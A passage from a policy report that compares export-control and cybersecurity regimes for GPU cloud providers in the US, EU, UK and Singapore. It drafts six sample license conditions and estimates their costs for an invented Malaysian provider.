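| Inspection | Site visits, audits, scans and requests for evidence, but only after signs of a violation at medium-sized providers | Inspections and requests for information | Audits, documents and site visits, with a warrant if the occupier refuses entry |
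| Maximum fine | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for large providers | Under the bill, £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious ordinary breaches | S$1 million or 10% of annual turnover in Singapore |
| Power to stop the service | Suspension of a certificate or authorization, if there is one | Orders to fix faults, but no cloud license to revoke | Suspension for up to a year, or revocation |

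Singapore's rules on documents are especially useful for checking customer records. A provider cannot refuse to give IMDA a document merely because it promised a customer confidentiality, and it does not breach that contract by handing the document over carefully and in good faith. Other legal protections still apply. IMDA can demand a document only if it needs it to check compliance with the law, a code or a license condition, so it would probably have to create a duty to check customers before it could demand tenant lists for that purpose.

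The fines depend on different measures of turnover. For a provider with a worldwide turnover of 2 billion in the relevant currency, including 200 million in Singapore, the maximum would be €40 million in the EU, £80 million under the UK bill and S$20 million in Singapore. A member state may set a higher maximum than the EU requires. Singapore's maximum penalty for ignoring a written direction is only S$100,000, although IMDA can also suspend the license.

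Suspension could cost a provider far more than a fine. A provider renting out 8,000 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour would lose $384,000 in revenue a day, or about $140 million a year. But Singapore licenses only the providers whose failure would disrupt many businesses, so suspending one could cause the kind of outage the law is supposed to prevent. IMDA might find it easier to shorten a license or add a condition, and the bill allows both when a violation is not serious enough for suspension.

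## Writing a security practice into a license condition

A license condition achieves little unless the operator can tell what it requires and an inspector can tell whether the operator has complied. The table compares eight legal texts on these points. Only the two US rules of 2026 and the EU's rules are in force.

| Legal text | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Plan, practice or result | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
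|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024 (never final) | US cloud providers and, through them, foreign resellers | A foreign customer opens an account | Practice: identity checks, or an approved program against abuse | The provider certifies each year; BIS may audit | Fines; prison for willful violations |
| Data Center VEU, October 2024 (status unclear) | Data center operators that apply | The operator wants chips without separate licenses | Plan, plus conditions in BIS's letter | A committee of US departments; on-site reviews | Loss of the authorization |
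| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (rescinded) | Operators with VEU status | The operator receives chips under that status | Practice: mostly named controls | An outside assessor every year; BIS | Loss of the authorization or of further chips |
| US rule of January 2026 | Chip exporters | An application to sell H200-class chips to China or Macau | Plan: the buyer's description of its customer checks and physical security | BIS; a laboratory tests the chips only | Presumption of denial if certifications are missing |
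| US rule of November 2026 | Chip exporters, and operators that change a chip's use | Knowledge that a data center will provide over 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or Group D:5 | Result: no such service without a license. Practice: checks on customers | BIS | Blacklisting, or a ban on further chips |
| EU rules (NIS2) | Medium-sized and large clouds and data centers | Offering services in the EU | Practice, suited to the risk | National authorities | Fines and orders |
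| UK bill | Data centers from 1 megawatt; clouds, except small companies | Offering services in the UK | Practice, judged against a government framework | UK regulators | Fines and orders |
| Singapore law (no start date yet) | Data centers from 10 megawatts; clouds earning S$100 million a year from local users | Operating above those sizes | Practice, with details to follow in codes | The regulator, IMDA | Fines, suspension or revocation |

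All eight rely first on the company's own records or statements and let officials ask for more. None appears to set a deadline for answering complaints about a tenant. The first test in the 2026 US rules is the customer's nationality, while in the EU, UK and Singaporean rules it is the provider's size. Only the AI Diffusion Rule required an outsider to certify a data center's cybersecurity every year.

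### One provider under several rules

Larchfield Compute is an invented Malaysian company with 40 employees and 2,000 H100s in its own 2.5-megawatt building. At $2 per GPU-hour, it earns at most $35 million a year. It rents out its chips as follows:

| Customers | H100s | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| One AI developer, on bare metal | 1,024 | 16.2 million |
| Three medium-sized companies, on bare metal | 256 each | 4.05 million each |
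| About 300 small customers, in virtual machines | 208 in total | 3.3 million in total |

Under the November rule, new shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia need a license regardless of who rents them, because Larchfield has no US parent. Larchfield would also need a license to serve the AI developer if that company had a Chinese parent. Each medium-sized customer is far below the threshold of 12 million, but if all three had Chinese parents and BIS counted them together, they would exceed it by just over 1%.

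If Larchfield sold services in the EU, its revenue and servers would make it a medium-sized company under NIS2, and authorities would inspect it only after they saw signs of a violation. Its building would be large enough for the UK bill to cover. In Singapore, it would need neither of the new licenses.

BIS can put security conditions in the license for the shipment. The exporter would normally apply for the license, but BIS could require Larchfield to accept the conditions in writing. BIS already does something similar in the VEU program, where it requires a statement signed by someone who can legally bind the company.

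### Drafting choices

A condition can name a control, such as "run every customer's containers inside a virtual machine", or an outcome, such as "no tenant can read another tenant's data". Named controls are easier to plan for and inspect, but they go out of date, and an operator can install one badly and still comply. An outcome lets the operator use something better, but an inspector may learn that it has failed only after a theft. For tenant isolation, an outcome seems workable because an inspector can rent a server and try to cross the barrier. For logs and firmware, named controls are safer because a failure may stay hidden until an investigator needs the evidence.

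The choice between fixed text and a reference to a standard that changes over time is harder. A condition written in September 2024 that named version 1.16.2 of Nvidia's Container Toolkit would have locked in an incomplete fix. A reference to "the vendor's current advice" would have kept up, but it would also have let Nvidia change a legal duty by editing a web page. A reference can also import vague wording: FedRAMP's patch deadlines are worded with "should", so an operator whose license cited them could argue that they were optional. A reasonable compromise is to cite the latest version of a standard, give operators 90 days to adopt changes, and put urgent patch deadlines in the license itself.

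Tiers based on TPP would spare small companies some of the work. The AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for small orders, which allowed shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year to any one recipient, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That is 1,699 H100s. Because the limit applied per calendar year, Larchfield could have stayed within it by buying most of its chips in December and the rest in January. The same limit would allow only 448 of Nvidia's newer GB300 GPUs.

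TPP is a sensible measure for deciding which customers to investigate, because it measures how much computing power they get. It is a poor guide to how well a provider should isolate its tenants, because a container flaw on an eight-GPU server exposes the other tenants on that server however many GPUs the provider owns.

Governments also have to decide whether a license condition should apply to the chip's exporter or the data center's operator. Exporters are few, large and easy for the US government to reach. Nvidia expanded its export control program on November 30, days before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). But an exporter cannot see who logs in to a data center two years after the sale. The operator can, though there are hundreds of operators and many are abroad.

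It makes sense for the chip exporter to be responsible for checking the cloud operator, and for the operator to be responsible for its tenants. The exporter's duties could be modeled on a proposed US procurement rule on semiconductors linked to certain foreign governments. According to DLA Piper (2026), the rule would require contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into their supply chains, certify the result and disclose any problems they know of. An exporter could likewise check the operator before each sale and report warning signs.

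The last choice is whether to bind every provider or exempt those with good programs, an option the 2024 proposal offered. The ownership check should be mandatory, because monitoring may miss a well-behaved front company. An operator could meet a technical condition by another method if it shows that the method protects tenants equally well. An operator that invests in an alternative would need the grace period and due process that Kelly and Saade recommend.

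### Six sample conditions

1. *Ownership checks.* Before giving a customer more than 4 million TPP, counting related accounts together, the operator must identify the customer's ultimate parent, anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it, who will pay and who will use the machines. The operator must repeat the check every year and whenever it learns of a change.
2. *Abuse response.* The operator must publish an address for complaints and keep someone on call. Within four hours of a credible report of a continuing attack, that person must examine the account's activity, take the mildest step likely to stop the harm and record the reason.
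3. *Log retention.* The operator must keep orders, administrative logins, machine assignments and each tenant's power and traffic totals for 12 months, and detailed security logs for 30 days. It must not log customers' code, data or prompts under this condition.
4. *Patch deadlines.* When a vendor announces a flaw that could let a tenant reach the host or another tenant, the operator must install the fix or the vendor's workaround within four days on all software that the operator runs. It must install other security updates within 30 days.
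5. *Changing tenants.* Before giving a server to a new tenant, the operator must clear its GPU memory and disks. If the previous tenant could have changed the firmware, the operator must rewrite it from trusted copies and check it through a path that the tenant could not control.
6. *Incident reports.* If an intruder reaches a tenant's data or the operator's management systems, or chips go missing, the operator must warn the regulator and affected customers within 24 hours of discovery. It must send a fuller account within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

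The next table applies four of the tests of reasonableness. The fifth, proportionate cost, needs more explanation.

| Condition | Threat it answers | Do competent providers already do it? | Does the operator control it? | Evidence for an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership checks | Barred companies and their fronts | BIS now expects it, but practice probably varies | It controls what it asks, not whether the answers are true | Files on customers that the inspector picks from billing records |
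| Abuse response | Crime, outside attacks and stolen accounts | Yes, at large clouds | Yes | A test complaint, and the records of real ones |
| Log retention | Abuse that someone discovers late | Partly: Nvidia requires 30 days of security logs from AI clouds | Yes, for records made outside the tenant's system | The records for a day chosen at random |
| Patch deadlines | Attacks on the host or other tenants | The best do, but many neoclouds patch monthly | Yes, except for software that tenants install | A version check from a rented server, and installation dates |
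| Changing tenants | Leftover data and altered firmware | CoreWeave starts each server clean; others vary | Yes, if vendors supply trusted firmware and tools | Wiping records matched to rentals, and attestation of servers the inspector picks |
| Incident reports | Break-ins that could spread | EU law already requires similar reports | Yes | Internal security tickets compared with the reports sent |

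### Costs and difficult cases

*Ownership checks.* The limit of 4 million TPP is a third of BIS's threshold. If a company splits an order above 12 million among three providers, at least one of them will have to investigate the company. At Larchfield, the condition applies to the AI developer and the three medium-sized companies. The four checks would cost $18,000 a year, or about 0.05% of revenue, at $4,500 each, the top of the range that banks reported for KYC reviews. The 300 small customers would not have to provide anything extra.

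US banking policy is moving away from repeated ownership checks. In November 2026 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency, proposed to relieve banks of them when existing customers open new accounts. EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules* (2026) reports that the proposal would make existing relief permanent. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) lists it among three key changes. A cloud regulator should therefore explain why it wants a check every year. One good reason is that a customer's ultimate parent determines whether the service needs a license, so a sale of the customer can make a lawful rental unlawful.

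US federal records will also be little help in identifying a customer's owners. FinCEN has exempted US companies from reporting their owners under the Corporate Transparency Act, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Permanently Lifts Certain Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). A provider that rents to a Delaware company would have to ask the company who owns it and check the answer against contracts and bank details.

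*Abuse response.* Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes about five employees, an eighth of Larchfield's staff, so the condition requires only that someone be on call. That person needs the authority to act. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* says that Bank of America's settlement over failures in its money-laundering controls alerted compliance officers to the danger of monitoring systems without proper oversight or empowered investigators. A cloud provider would have much the same problem if it let nobody act on its detector's alarms.

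*Log retention.* The condition limits year-long retention to totals because detailed readings can reveal what a customer is working on. Storage cost is a weaker argument against long retention. If Larchfield recorded ten eight-byte measurements per GPU every minute, it would collect only about 84 gigabytes a year.

*Patch deadlines.* This condition scores lowest on the test of existing practice, so small operators should have perhaps six months to build the tools. The four-day limit matches FedRAMP's recommendation for its lightest class. An update may interrupt a training run, and stopping 1,024 GPUs for an hour wastes about $2,000 of computing. A customer with a whole cluster to itself could reasonably ask in writing for a short delay if the flaw does not expose the operator's shared systems.

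If resetting a server takes an hour, Larchfield would lose $2,048 in rent preparing the AI developer's 128 servers for a new tenant. When small customers leave, Larchfield would only have to clear memory and disks.

The deadlines for incident reports match the EU's, so a company that sells in Europe could send nearly the same report to both regulators. The US procurement proposal also uses 72 hours for some notices. Operators may hide incidents if they can lose their license for reporting them, so the regulator should promise not to treat a prompt report as a breach in itself.

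### A tempting condition that fails

A condition that reads "The operator must prevent all malicious use of its accelerators" names no specific threat, so Larchfield could not tell whether to hire an investigator or replace its network cards, even though the wording sounds stricter than all six conditions together. No provider has prevented all malicious use, and Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud have all had to deal with abuse.

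Larchfield also lacks the control it would need to meet the condition. A fraudster who rents one server under a convincing name and writes phishing emails with a freely available model may look like any other small customer. An inspector could prove a violation after a victim complained, but could never confirm that Larchfield was complying. The company could reduce its risk only by reading customers' data and closing accounts on weak evidence, which would harm far more lawful customers than criminals.

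The AI Diffusion Rule came close to this mistake with its duty to prevent military misuse and human rights abuses. A fairer version would punish an operator that ignored a warning or skipped a required check, and protect one that ran the checks but was still deceived by a customer.

### Who would inspect

BIS traditionally uses end-use checks to find out whether exported goods are where they should be. An official can count chips in a day or two, but testing six security conditions takes longer and requires different skills. If two inspectors spent ten working days on each of the 323 GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis counted, the inspections would take about 29 people working full-time for a year. Inspecting a third of the providers each year would take about ten people.

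BIS may struggle to provide even that. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes growing bipartisan criticism of proposed cuts to the agency's budget. In *Mind the Gap*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Powers (2026) writes that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. That combination is bad for a company like Larchfield, which needs someone to answer its questions and cannot afford a Washington law firm. It is also a reason to write conditions that operators can understand without help.

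Independent assessors could do most of the routine work, and the chip-testing laboratories in the January rule on sales to China are a useful model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets each laboratory choose its own sample, and security assessors could likewise choose which servers and customer files to examine. If BIS disqualifies a laboratory, its clients lose the favorable review policy until they find another. For security assessments, a short transition period would be fairer to operators that had done nothing wrong.

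Self-certification costs little and gives the regulator a person to hold responsible for a false statement. It works for simple facts, such as whether the operator has published an address for complaints. It would not have exposed the dashboard key that SemiAnalysis found, because the provider apparently did not know about it. For Larchfield, a sensible arrangement might be a signed statement and an outside test every year, plus a government visit every three years and after any serious complaint.

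### Fines, blacklists and lost chips

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set the maximum civil fine at the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Larchfield's 250 servers would cost about $67.5 million at $270,000 each, so a violation involving all of them could in theory bring a fine of $135 million, nearly four years of the company's revenue. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are rising, that government training and outreach have slowed, and that pending bills could raise fines further.

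BIS has also shown that it will withdraw a privilege. It removed companies from the VEU program in December 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024) and again in 2025. The 2025 removals concerned chip manufacturers, so they are only indirect evidence of how BIS would treat a cloud company.

The United States has now blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of passing on Nvidia chips, and other companies have done much of the enforcement. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven blacklisted companies, including Megaspeed. ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reports that the landlord DayOne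 is ending its contracts with a Megaspeed unit that rented 18 megawatts of capacity. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-GPU server, that could power up to 14,400 H100s.

Two lenders, Citigroup and JPMorgan, have also reportedly added US chip export terms to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, which used to supply Megaspeed (Dina, 2026, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*). Banks and landlords can act without a government inspection, and few data center companies can operate without them.

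But private enforcement can hurt companies that have done nothing illegal. A company can be blacklisted without a court finding it guilty, and a landlord that cuts off a neocloud also cuts off the neocloud's lawful customers. For most breaches of a license condition, a regulator should first order the company to fix the problem, then limit new customers or new chips, and revoke the license only for deliberate or repeated violations. A company that knowingly serves a barred customer could lose its license at once.

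### Protecting customers and small providers

Ownership files contain passports, contracts and sometimes the names of secret investors, which makes them attractive to thieves. The operator should encrypt them, restrict who can read them and delete them after a fixed period, such as the two years in the 2024 proposal. Inspectors can read most files on site and take copies only when they suspect a violation. They should not get customers' code, prompts or models through an ordinary inspection.

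Customers also need a way to challenge a mistake. The 2024 proposal required a process for those whom a provider wrongly rejected, but the appeals in Singapore's law belong to the licensee, not to its tenants. A license could add the following to the abuse condition:

> The operator must tell a suspended customer the reason, unless a court or the police forbid it, and preserve the customer's data for 30 days. An employee who did not make the decision must answer any appeal within two working days. If the suspension was a mistake, the operator must refund the customer for the lost time.

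A mistaken two-day suspension of 256 GPUs would cost Larchfield about $24,600 in refunds, which is enough to make it careful but could also make it hesitate during a real attack. Restricting only the suspicious traffic for the first few hours would reduce both risks. An inspector could ask what share of suspensions the operator had reversed. A high share would suggest careless decisions, though zero might mean that nobody reads the appeals.

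The six conditions would cost Larchfield roughly as follows:

| Item | Assumed cost per year |
|---|---|
| Four ownership checks | $18,000 |
| Payments to staff on call | $60,000 |
| One engineer for patches, resets and logs | $150,000 |
| Outside test of tenant isolation | $30,000 |
| Total | $258,000, or 0.7% of maximum revenue |

A provider with 64 H100s could not exceed the limit for ownership checks even if it rented them all to one customer, but the other items would cost it $240,000, or 21% of its revenue. If it joined a shared complaints desk for $12,500 a year and needed only a quarter of an engineer's time, the total would fall to $80,000, or about 7%. That is still a heavy burden, and any certificates its customers expect would add to it.

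US regulators have not had to examine this burden in their recent chip rules. BIS issued the January rule without analyzing its effect on small businesses, because the law does not require that analysis when an agency may skip public comment. A regulator that adopts security conditions should do the analysis anyway. It could then pay for shared services or accept an existing certificate in place of a new audit. It should not exempt small providers from urgent patches or from clearing memory between tenants, because their customers' data is just as easy to steal.
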